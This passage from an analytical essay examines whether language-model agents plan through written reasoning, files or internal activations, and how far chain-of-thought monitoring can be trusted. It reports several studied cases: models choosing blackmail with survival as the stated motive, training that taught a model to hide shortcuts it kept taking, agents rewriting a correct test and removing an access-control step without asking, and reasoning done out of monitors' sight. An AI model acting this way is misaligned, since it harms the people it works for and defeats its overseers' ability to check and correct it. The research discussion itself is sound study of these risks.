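Removing a sentence may not remove the idea, since models often write it again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. They studied a scenario in which a model learns of an employee's affair and can use it for blackmail. The models often wrote apparent motives, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a choice between two equally likely outcomes, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of three or four percentage points. Removing sentences that set out a plan, such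 as emailing the employee about the affair, had a larger effect.

In both studies, plans in the reasoning text were among the sentences that most affected the outcome, and in the blackmail scenario they affected it more than the stated reason for acting did. This is some of the best evidence that written plans can guide a model. But both studies tested plans within a single stretch of reasoning, and the outcome was an answer or one response, not a long series of actions.

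Macar and colleagues also tested whether artificial edits to the reasoning give misleading results. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other models or other pieces of reasoning had average effects near zero, and the models often ignored or quickly reversed them. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point, and that the experimenters selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail.

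This seems to conflict with Okcu and colleagues' results, where one handwritten sentence was usually enough to change the move. The results probably differ because Okcu and colleagues made the model choose immediately after the added sentence, whereas Macar and colleagues let it go on reasoning, which gave it a chance to detect and correct the insertion. The first method measures the effect of the text as it stands, and the second measures how much of that effect remains after the model has had a chance to correct it, which is closer to how an agent works.

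Some errors arise without any tampering. In the log-file task, a note could be correct when the model wrote it and become false when the background job switched the lock. Mouseli and Moayedi examined 75 cases where Qwen3-8B had noted that a file was unlocked and the job then locked it. When the model acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its old notes in the context and in 10 cases without them. Since the model wrote these notes itself, unnatural text can't explain the effect. The content of the notes misled the agent, much as an out-of-date task list might.

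### Adding a hint

Another method changes the context instead of the reasoning text. The experimenter adds something that should influence the answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B, and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that biased prompts could change models' answers without the explanations mentioning the bias. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found similar omissions in models trained to reason at length.

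Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave misleading hints to 12 open-weight models and found 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint. In 11.8% of these cases, neither the reasoning nor the final answer acknowledged the hint. In more than half, the final answer did not acknowledge it. The hint was therefore acknowledged much more often in the reasoning text than in the answers users see. These percentages depend on the assumption that the hint caused the wrong answer, but a model can also arrive at a hinted answer by an ordinary mistake.

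Macar and colleagues tested whether reasoning that doesn't mention a hint still affects the answer, since the omission is sometimes taken as proof that the reasoning was only for show. They picked 40 questions on which a hint made a model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they found reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it finish. The more of the reasoning they supplied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

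The reasoning didn't mention the hint but was still influenced by it. Macar and colleagues suggest that the hint influences many small choices during the reasoning, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across their examples, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. An incomplete text can therefore have a large effect on what the model does, partly because the model that reads it has no information about what was left out.

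Training can make reasoning text less complete. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning text. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions stayed roughly constant, so applying the penalty to the text probably taught the model to mention shortcuts less often while it kept taking them. These figures don't show whether its reasoning still helped to produce the solutions.

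### An effect, an effect through content, and a complete account

Calling reasoning text "faithful" can mean that it affects what the agent does, that it does so through its content, or that it states everything that matters to the action. People often don't distinguish these claims, but each can be true without the next, and testing them requires different experiments.

*The text has an effect* if changing it in any way changes the action. A robot controller in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) meets this standard but little more, because the robot didn't do what the text described. The controller writes reasoning before each short series of movements. Removing the reasoning changed 18.6% of these series, and replacing it with gibberish changed 22.2%. Reversing its meaning, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", changed only 18.8% and made no detectable difference to how close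 the gripper came to its target.

*The text has its effect through its content* if changes in its meaning lead to corresponding changes in action and changes that preserve its meaning don't affect the action. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by giving Qwen3-8B each of five texts before the same 400 decisions. The table shows what share of the model's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked file.

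| Text before the command | Attempts on locked files |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Rows of dots | 47% |
| Reasoning from another episode | 82% |
| An accurate table of which files are locked | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 6% |

The dots rule out extra length as the explanation, and the reasoning from another episode rules out fluent writing on the right subject. The accurate table contained all the facts the model needed, but the model still often moved files that the table listed as locked. Similarly, changing only the statements about locks in the swap experiment altered the action in just one pair, while swapping the whole text had a large effect. Mouseli and Moayedi infer that the action follows the text's conclusions about what to do. If they are right, the part of the reasoning that guides the agent is the part most like a plan.

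*The text states all that matters* only if nothing else has an important influence on the action. Hints are one counterexample, and memory notes are another. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examined notes that recent Claude models had kept from earlier, harmless tasks. On a job with a faulty fraud check, Claude Sonnet 5 left a correct test alone in all 12 sessions without a note, but rewrote the test when it had any of six such notes. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 removed an access-control step without asking because it had a note from a session in which it had deleted a scratch file. A person who read that note would have had no warning about access controls.

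Whether a written plan controls an agent depends on whether the plan's content affects what the agent does. The plan doesn't also have to give all of the agent's reasons, just as a travel itinerary doesn't have to explain why someone is travelling. But someone who reads the plan to check for hidden aims also needs it to include all of those reasons, and an agent can follow its plan exactly even if the plan leaves some out.

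## Planning inside the model that is never written down

In Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment, the model's choice of move was usually fixed in its activations hundreds of tokens before it appeared in the text. If whole plans can exist in activations without being written down, the date-parser agent may have been following a plan that appeared only partly, or not at all, in its list.

### Reading a plan from the activations

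Researchers look for *unwritten planning* in language models much as Bush and colleagues did in the Sokoban network. They decode a later word or action from the activations, then alter the activations to change it. The most important evidence is whether the output in between changes too. It should if the model was planning how to reach a word at the end of a sentence, but not if it had merely stored that word for later use.

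In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) say a model does *forward planning* when it represents a later word early, and *backward planning* when it uses that representation to choose the words in between. They call planning "implicit" when it happens in activations and "explicit" when the model writes it out. By Kirsh's standard, though, a plan in the activations could be at least as explicit for the model as a written list.

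Rhyme is a convenient test of planning because a writer who waits until the end of a line to choose its last word will often find that nothing fits. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". As Maar and colleagues recount, activations at the line break represented "rabbit" before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. "Rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with the first line equally well, so the activations represented more than the sound to match. The middle of the line also changed to suit the new ending.

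That evidence came from a few examples in one model, whose weights Anthropic doesn't publish. Maar and colleagues looked for the same effect in 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 105 opening lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". To steer a model from family A to family B, they averaged its activations h at the end of the opening lines in each family and took the difference:

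s = 1.5 × (mean h for B − mean h for A)

They added s to the activations at a single token near the end of a family A line and let the model write the next line. In nearly all the models, steered lines ended in family B about as often as ordinary lines ended in the correct rhyme. The exceptions were among the models that rhymed worst without steering. Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

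To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from second lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick" and asked each model to supply it again without seeing the opening line. Every model chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the rest of the line had already made that rhyme more likely.

The steering might change only the model's record of how the first line ended, which the model might not use until it needs a rhyme. This objection applies less to a second experiment, in which the models answered questions whose answer was a noun. Steering at the end of the question changed both the noun and the words before it, including whether the model wrote "a" or "an". A model can't reliably choose between "a" and "an" unless it has at least narrowed down the noun that follows.

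Anthropic published a more direct way of reading such states in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, the method averages how a small change in the activations h at one token affects the network's final layer at that token and later ones:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

Combining this with the network's last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the activations. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to produce the word, now or later. The researchers call this the *Jacobian lens*.

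The researchers gave a Claude model the line "The soldier marched into the night", and it replied "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When they replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". Both words rhyme with "night", so the swap must have changed the planned word itself. It also changed the word the model wrote before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning".

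The lens also picks up intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model represents "spider" without writing it, and swapping that internal representation for "ant" changes its answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the lens's output at successively later layers.

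The model is carrying out the steps in this sequence, which is different from representing them in advance, though the sequence might look like a three-step plan. Similarly, seeing a cook chop, fry and serve doesn't by itself show that the cook had all three stages in mind before starting.

### One word or many steps

A planned rhyme, like a thermostat's setting, specifies a result but no steps towards it. The model does more than a thermostat, because it chooses words that lead naturally to the ending. But a plan that fixes only the ending is still much simpler than the date-parser list, which has four actions in order. The Jacobian lens isn't well suited to finding a plan like the list, since it reads only concepts that correspond to a single token. It could show "test" or "parser", but not which comes first.

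In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for longer plans. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, reasoning before it moved. A classifier trained on the model's activations recovered a rough map of the grid, in which the positions of the agent and the goal were each off by less than two squares on average. This is some evidence of a world model, which Carlsmith's account requires.

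They then trained a small network, the *decoder*, to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations at three tokens. The decoder had to predict all ten at once so that it couldn't use its early guesses to work out the later ones. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time with activations from just before the model began reasoning, and 66.5% with activations from just after. But activations from before the reasoning did better on sequences of five or more moves, where the decoder got the first five all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%.

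Random guessing among four directions, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, is too low a baseline for the decoder. A shortest route on an open grid uses at most two directions, and guessing between those two would get five moves right about 3% of the time. A decoder that can tell roughly where the agent and the goal are could therefore do fairly well even if the model had not planned a route. Arghal and colleagues reply that a decoder working out the route itself should improve as it gets larger, whereas their four-layer decoder did no better overall than the two-layer one. However, they trained it on only 3,000 runs, and larger networks often do worse when data is scarce.

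They also altered the activations, using examples in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the agent's moves only when they edited every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. They never replaced a decoded route with another to see whether the agent would take it. Bush and colleagues did this with the Sokoban network, and it usually worked, but that network had learned only one puzzle. It also feeds its activations back into itself from one moment to the next, which an ordinary language model can't do. The evidence that language models plan a word ahead without writing it down is therefore much better than the evidence that they hold a whole sequence of actions this way.

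### Whether such states are intentions

The philosopher Iwan Williams has asked whether states like the planned rhyme resemble intentions. The state for "rabbit" plays, on a small scale, some of the roles that Bratman gives to intentions in his example of the flight home. It settles how the line will end, leads the model to find suitable means, such as a comparison with something starving, and rules out continuations that wouldn't fit the word.

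The state might simply be a prediction that the line will end in *rabbit*, since pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. Unlike a weather forecast, though, the state affects the outcome, because changing it changes the words that bring about the ending. The philosopher J. David Velleman argues that human intentions are also a kind of expectation, one that people make true by acting on it. On his view, the state could be both a prediction and an intention.

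A planned rhyme least resembles an intention in its stability. Bratman's intentions resist reconsideration and coordinate a person's activities over days, while a planned rhyme has no obvious use after the end of the line. The rhyme experiments also don't test how the model responds to an obstacle. If an experimenter forced an awkward word into the middle of the line, a model with something like an intention should try other ways to end on "rabbit" before switching to another word. Until someone tests this, the planned rhyme is best compared to what a speaker has in mind halfway through a sentence, which is much less than an agent needs for an afternoon of repairs.

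### Why long plans have needed text

A language model can do only a limited amount of thinking before it produces each token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that researchers call this limit the model's "depth", and compares written reasoning to jotting down one's working on a hard maths problem.

The network's layers run in a fixed order. What layer 10 computes for one token can affect layer 11 and above for that token and later ones, but never layer 9. In a network with L layers, a chain of dependent steps can be at most about L long, however much text the model reads. A result can return to the bottom layer only through the token the model writes, which becomes input to the next forward pass. After n written tokens, the longest possible chain is about n × L.

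This is also why rows of dots, like those in Pfau's experiment, can't replace written reasoning. The model writes the same dot whatever it has worked out, so the dots can't carry a result back to the bottom layer.

Checking a long plan usually takes many steps in sequence, because to tell whether action 50 is possible, a model generally has to know what the first 49 did. If the actions only shuffle a few objects, the model can take a shortcut by combining the actions in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which covers up to 2^k actions in k rounds. There may be no such shortcut when each action's effect depends on many details of the situation.

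Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) makes this precise for transformers, the type of network behind almost all language models. Without intermediate tokens, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, using gates that can count how many of their inputs are on. Their results for a model that writes before it answers depend on how the number of written tokens grows with the length n of the input:

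- With about log n tokens, the model can do only slightly more than before.
- With a number of tokens proportional to n, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in.
- With a number of tokens that grows as a power of n, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

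The proofs of such results have the model act as a simple computer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the written tokens record the machine's state and memory, and the transformer carries out the computation one step at a time. Li and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that, with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. They also trained models on several problems that are hard to solve in parallel, and found that written steps helped most when the network had few layers.

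These theorems have limited bearing on any particular agent. They describe what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may not find that setting. They concern how difficulty grows as inputs get longer without limit, so they don't rule out a deep network planning ten or twenty steps in a single pass. The claim that written tokens add computational power also depends on the widespread but unproved belief that TC⁰ is smaller than the larger classes. The proofs also don't require the tokens to be readable, so they would apply equally to a model that wrote its intermediate results in a private code.

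### What models can now do without writing

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published measurements from its tests of frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee agents are weakening, some faster than they anticipated. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI tested earlier was about six minutes.

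The 40 minutes measure how hard the problems are for people, not the length of any plan inside the model. A student may spend most of that time looking for a trick that the model recognises at once. Still, the model probably has to work through several unwritten steps to solve such problems, like the 21 and 42 on the way to 49.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links this ability to *perplexity*, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

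perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here x₁ to x_N are the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without writing out their reasoning, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence of this link. This may be because people often write down a conclusion without the working behind it, so a model has to do the working silently to predict the conclusion. Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so developers can't easily make better models without this effect.

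Wang and colleagues found that some changes to a network's architecture have the same effect. One candidate is *recurrent depth*, in which the network passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, which lengthens the chain of steps without adding text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a model can do with written reasoning, in the same number of iterations. A network that looped enough times could in principle do all its planning without writing any of it down.

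In September 2026 *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). He also said that the computations of current frontier models, including Astra, are less than twice as deep as GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese translation of an article by the engineer Sebastian Raschka.

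If Pachocki is right, extra depth probably doesn't account for most of the rise from six minutes to 40, and the newer model must be making better use of its layers. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, likewise doubts that looping explains why Astra writes less. He thinks a stronger model needs to write less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Astra's reasoning text is also less revealing. In OpenAI's own tests, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, it contained less evidence of misbehaviour than the reasoning text of earlier models.

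All of this concerns reasoning before an answer or during a single task. A plan for a long project also has to last, and an unwritten plan normally disappears when the scaffold clears the context, unless something like the encrypted item in a compacted Codex conversation carries it over. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a measure of the longest chain of reasoning a system can carry out unseen. The measure counts unreadable long-term memory, even if all the model's short-term reasoning is readable.

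### The safety argument from readable plans

In 2023 the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that language agents reduce the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI. They had in mind designs like Park and colleagues' simulated town. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. How great the risk is depends largely on how hard it is to give AI systems the right goals and to understand what they are doing.
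2. A language agent's goals, beliefs and plans are sentences in ordinary language, and these guide its actions.
3. People can therefore tell a language agent what to pursue, and can read what it is going to do.
4. So the risk is lower if advanced AI consists of language agents than if it consists of agents trained only by reward.

The last step compares language-model agents with agents whose designers have to express a goal as a numerical reward. An agent trained on such a reward may learn to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend, and any plans it has are somewhere in its activations.

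Experiments that edit reasoning text give premise 2 some support, though the effect varies a great deal between models and tasks. But the argument also depends on the agent having no other important plan, since otherwise a person who reads the written plan doesn't learn what the agent is going to do. The file can't guarantee this, because the model's activations can represent things the file leaves out.

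The limits on a forward pass used to fill this gap fairly well. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* points out that a model that can do little serial reasoning unseen has to use the text for any task that requires a lot of it. Planning to take power would presumably be such a task, since it would involve many steps and other people's reactions to them. In 2023 one could therefore be fairly confident that a language agent had no elaborate secret plan, because it had nowhere to work one out. AISI's and OpenAI's results weaken that confidence for problems of moderate length, but they don't yet remove it for plans that would take a person days to work out.

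Some harmful plans, however, are short. Deciding to skip a test and not mention it takes one step, which even a small model could manage in a single forward pass. The computational argument therefore gives little assurance that a model would have to write such a plan down.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could still argue that text showing only part of a plan is better than no text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and final output. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call such monitoring a promising but imperfect opportunity and warn that it may be fragile. The benefit of monitoring is a good reason to prefer language agents to agents that write nothing, but it justifies expecting a much smaller reduction in risk than if the agents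 wrote down all of their plans.

Activations may also become easier to read. The Jacobian lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model that Anthropic's researchers trained to write malicious code. If tools like this improve, reading the network could provide some of the safety that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped to get from readable files. That would be a different argument from theirs, and it would apply equally to agents that keep no files.

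### How a written plan may be related to an unwritten one

The evidence is consistent with at least four relations between what an agent writes and what its activations represent. These lead to different predictions about when the plan's later steps appear in the activations and what happens when an experimenter changes the text.

| Relation | Are the later steps in the activations? | Effect of changing the text |
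|---|---|---|
| The text is the only plan | No, the model finds each step in the text when it needs it | Actions change |
| The text summarises an inner plan | Yes, before the model writes them | Little, if the inner plan survives |
| The text helps the model form an inner plan | Yes, but only once the model has written or read the text | Inner plan and actions both change |
| The text is unconnected with any inner plan | If there is an inner plan, its steps may differ from the written ones | None |

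The grid-world results fit the first and third rows better than the second. The decoder predicted the first move much better after the reasoning than before it, so the reasoning seems to have helped settle that move. If the reasoning had only summarised a finished route, the decoder should have done about as well before it. The later moves became harder to decode, as one would expect if the model put off choosing them.

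Changing the text can't always separate these relations. When an experimenter rewrites a list, the model recomputes its activations for the new words, so any inner plan it formed while writing the old ones is lost. A model that had only summarised its plan might then adopt the new list because it had no other plan left. To tell the difference, experimenters need to change the inner plan while leaving the text alone, which so far works for a rhyme but not for a route. Clearing the context is simpler because it leaves only the first and third relations, in which the file is either the fresh session's only plan or the means by which it forms a new one.

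Items in a single list can also relate to the model's inner plans in different ways. The date-parser agent may have chosen the day-first edit while reading the code, in which case the revised item four would summarize a choice it had already made. Writing "Read the parser and find the cause" may have helped it form a more detailed plan about which functions to look at. It may have written "Add a test for dates with two-digit years" only because such items are common in lists of this kind, without having an inner plan to add the test or forming one later.

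## Whether the planner is the model or the model together with its scaffold

When an agent continues a job after a context reset, one session has written the plan, the scaffold has stored it in a file, and another session carries it out. People would say that "the agent" planned the job, but "the agent" could refer to several things.

### Five candidates

The planner could be:

- the *weights*, the fixed numbers that training produced;
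- a *single forward pass*, in which the network uses those weights once to produce one token;
- a *run*, the series of forward passes in which a model extends one context, reading its own earlier words as it goes;
- the *scaffolded system*, which consists of the model, the scaffold and the stored text;
- a *team*, in which several models or scaffolded systems pass plans to one another.

Taken literally, people who say that "Claude" or "GPT" has a plan are attributing the plan to the weights. This is reasonable because nearly all of the date-parser agent's knowledge of parsers comes from the weights. But the philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, denies that the thing a user talks to is an abstract model. His reasons, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set them out in *Where is the Mind?*, include that a model doesn't change during a conversation and that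 it behaves very differently in different conversations. Plans make the problem worse. In Park and colleagues' simulated town, a single model ran all 25 characters, one of whom was planning a Valentine's Day party. If the weights were the planner, the same planner would have been organising the party and, in its 24 other roles, initially unaware of it.

A single forward pass is too brief to be the planner, though it can be a stage in planning. Some writers do defend the pass as a unit of some kind. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks the connection between one pass and the next is too thin for a mind to span them, and calls the lasting character in a conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, expects that one could alternate between two companies' models at every token and still get coherent text, and concludes that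 whatever we are talking to exists, at most, one token at a time. A pass can also represent a word the model will write later, as the rhyme experiments showed. But agentic planning includes carrying the plan out, and a pass ends long before the agent has run a single test.

The other three candidates last long enough. Which of them fits best depends partly on where the plan is.

### The same list in three places

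Suppose the date-parser agent writes its four items in its reasoning text and goes straight on to the repair. A single run writes the list, has it in context throughout and chooses every command. The scaffold executes the commands and returns the results. The repair depends on the scaffold, but a programmer's repair also depends on a keyboard, and we don't count the keyboard as part of the planner.

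Now suppose the scaffold saves the list to a file after item two and clears the context. A second run reads the file and makes the edit. The first run planned the last two items and the second executed them, so only the scaffolded system did both.

In a third version, a different company's model writes the list and the agent's own model follows it, so the writer and the follower no longer share weights. *Agent Lightning*, a 2025 framework for training agents, allows a single agent to use several models, so in its terms this would be one agent with two models. Anthropic's engineer would probably have called it a planner and a generator, though the software could be identical.

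| Where the list is | What chose the steps | What keeps the list available | What acts on it | Smallest candidate that includes all of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The run | The run's own context | The same run | The run |
| A file, after a reset | The first run | The scaffold and the file | A second run | The scaffolded system |
| A file from another model | A run of the other model | The scaffold and the file | A run of the agent's model | A team, or a system with two models |

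The last column doesn't prove who the planner is, because the second run could be said to adopt the plan when it reads the file, as a person might adopt a colleague's plan, and so to become a planner itself. This is most plausible if the run checks the plan against the code and revises it, as the date-parser agent did with item four, and least plausible if it carries out each line without considering anything else. If the programmer had written all four items, no model would have made the plan, although a model might still have planned how to carry out each item.

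### Runs and threads

The case for treating the run as the planner starts from the stored activations that connect one token to the next. Beckmann and Butlin point to these in reply to Birch, who holds that the only links between steps are the transcript and the unchanged weights. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 100 earlier positions through 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links, each conveying 128 numbers. The quantity alone proves little, but some of those numbers encode things like the planned word "rabbit", which influences each word of the line until the model writes it. A run therefore has some continuity of purpose that no one could find by reading the transcript.

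A run is a virtual object that doesn't correspond to any one machine. A provider may process successive steps of a conversation in New York, Texas and California, and each machine may be handling many other conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which also depends on computers in many places but is still a single cart that a customer can fill and empty.

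Chalmers's own candidate differs slightly from a run. He calls one instance of a model the *successor* of another, in a passage that Congdon quotes, if it receives the other's conversational history as its context. A *thread* is a series of instances in which each is the successor of the one before. A thread can therefore continue through a change of model mid-conversation, which happens when a service sends easy questions to one model and hard ones to another.

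Beckmann and Butlin disagree, concluding that a conversation that switches models partway through involves two minds, one after the other. Stored activations are useful only to the weights that computed them, so a new model has to reread the transcript and compute its own. They imagine a switch just after a model has written "His hunger", while it is planning to end on "rabbit". The new model gets the two words but not the planned ending, and might continue "grew into a lifelong habit". When the same model moves to another server and recomputes its activations from the same text, it gets almost exactly the same states, so they allow that one individual may continue.

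The difference between the thread and the run is smaller than it looks when the plan is written down, because a task list remains after the model is changed. An unwritten plan is lost, so which of the two is the better candidate for the planner depends on which kind of plan was guiding the work.

Neither does well with long jobs. A context reset keeps some files but not the conversational history, so on Chalmers's definition both the thread and the run end there. Compaction, which keeps a summary, is a borderline case. One could extend the definition so that a session counts as a successor if it inherits a progress file. But the thread's continuity would then depend on stored files and the software that delivers them, and the thread would be hard to distinguish from the scaffolded system. Chalmers's account concerns conversations, so this isn't a fault in it.

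Chalmers's account also requires little for a thread to believe or want something. A thread has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the belief, and Chalmers accepts that by this standard a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the flat. By the same standard, a thread could have a "quasi-plan" whether or not there was a task list.

### Stored sentences as beliefs and plans

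Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, give the most direct argument that the agent is the model together with its scaffold. They compare the model to a cerebral cortex, which does most of the cognitive processing but isn't the whole agent. In their view, the agent's beliefs, desires and plans are sentences in its files, which play those roles because the scaffold's program determines how the model processes them. They doubt that a model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

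In their example, the character's initial description included the goal of planning the Valentine's Day party. The program fed that goal to the model along with important memories, and the character invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers. Without the goal, it would be hard to see what these conversations had in common. The stored sentence also meets three conditions that Jerry Fodor set for beliefs and desires: it has a meaning that can be true or false, or satisfied or not; it has causal powers; and common-sense generalisations about beliefs and desires are largely true of it. They write that the language of thought in a language agent is English.

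The argument depends on what the software does with the sentences. In the simulated town, the program retrieved plans and presented them to the model as plans. A coding agent may have a list in its context but nothing that makes the model act on it, and naming the file `plan.md` doesn't make the list function as a plan.

*AI Wellbeing* itself raises a second difficulty. To avoid crediting fictional characters or Microsoft with minds, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose a further condition, based on a puppet. A marionette could behave as if it had beliefs, but the explanation of everything it does depends on the puppeteer's beliefs about what the marionette is doing. They suggest that such a thing has no mental states of its own. Park's program describes a character to the model and asks what that character would do next. If the model has beliefs about the character, the character looks very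 much like a marionette. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can avoid this conclusion by denying that the model has beliefs, but that is awkward for Goldstein, who, together with Levinstein, has argued that models have internal representations of the world.

Coding agents mostly avoid the puppet problem because their scaffolds ask the model to do the job rather than predict what some character would do. But that makes the run look like the planner and the files look like its notes.

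The third objection is that these systems are too unstable to be agents. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) argues that an agent must be identifiable, continue through time, persist from one session to another and behave consistently. Language models have difficulty meeting these conditions because they keep no record between calls, choose tokens partly at random, react to small changes of wording and deal with the world only through text. Files don't solve the problem because memory is "just another form of context". They may also make it unclear whether there are two agents or one, since two agents can share a memory store and one agent can switch between stores.

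An engineer could reply that software has clear identity conditions. *Quine* (2026) describes a design in which an agent's identity is its operating-system process number and its lasting memory is the file system. *Context Engineering* (2026) goes further and treats the model as replaceable: "the model can be swapped out, the agent persists". These criteria identify an agent but don't guarantee that it behaves consistently. If someone replaced its model, a system could keep its process number and files yet start making quite different plans.

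How much stability planning needs depends on how long the task takes. The agent repairing the date parser has to stay on course only for minutes. Perrier and Bennett's doubts matter more for an agent that is supposed to run a project for months.

### Planners made of parts that don't plan

Carlsmith accepts that a planner can consist of a model and some software. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* allows that many interacting systems, none of which plans, could together make up an agentic planner. He notes that all complex thinking consists of many simpler steps, so the simplicity of the parts doesn't show that the whole can't plan. He also expects that a well-coordinated set of specialised systems could act as one general agent. This matters for his argument about risk because a team of narrow, harmless systems may itself be neither narrow nor harmless.

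For his purposes, Carlsmith counts systems with humans as a central part, such as nations, corporations and parent-teacher organisations, as "human", though he adds that this doesn't make them innocuous. The programmer who asked for the date-parser repair and supplied the rule about running tests first isn't a central part of the agent, but one who had to choose every next step from a menu would be. Carlsmith offers no test for the many arrangements in between, where a person approves the plan and the agent does the rest.

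The idea that a whole can have an ability its parts lack is familiar from the debate about John Searle's Chinese room. In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following an enormous rulebook. People outside take him for a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding. According to the *systems reply*, the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds, only one of which understood Chinese.

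The argument has less force against planning than against understanding, because by Carlsmith's largely predictive standard, Searle's room could plan even if nobody in it understood anything. Anthropic's move away from task lists also resembles memorising the rulebook. If an older model needed its list to do a job, and a newer one does the same job in a single run without it, the tracking once done with the list now happens within the run. It would be odd to say that planning began only when the list became unnecessary.

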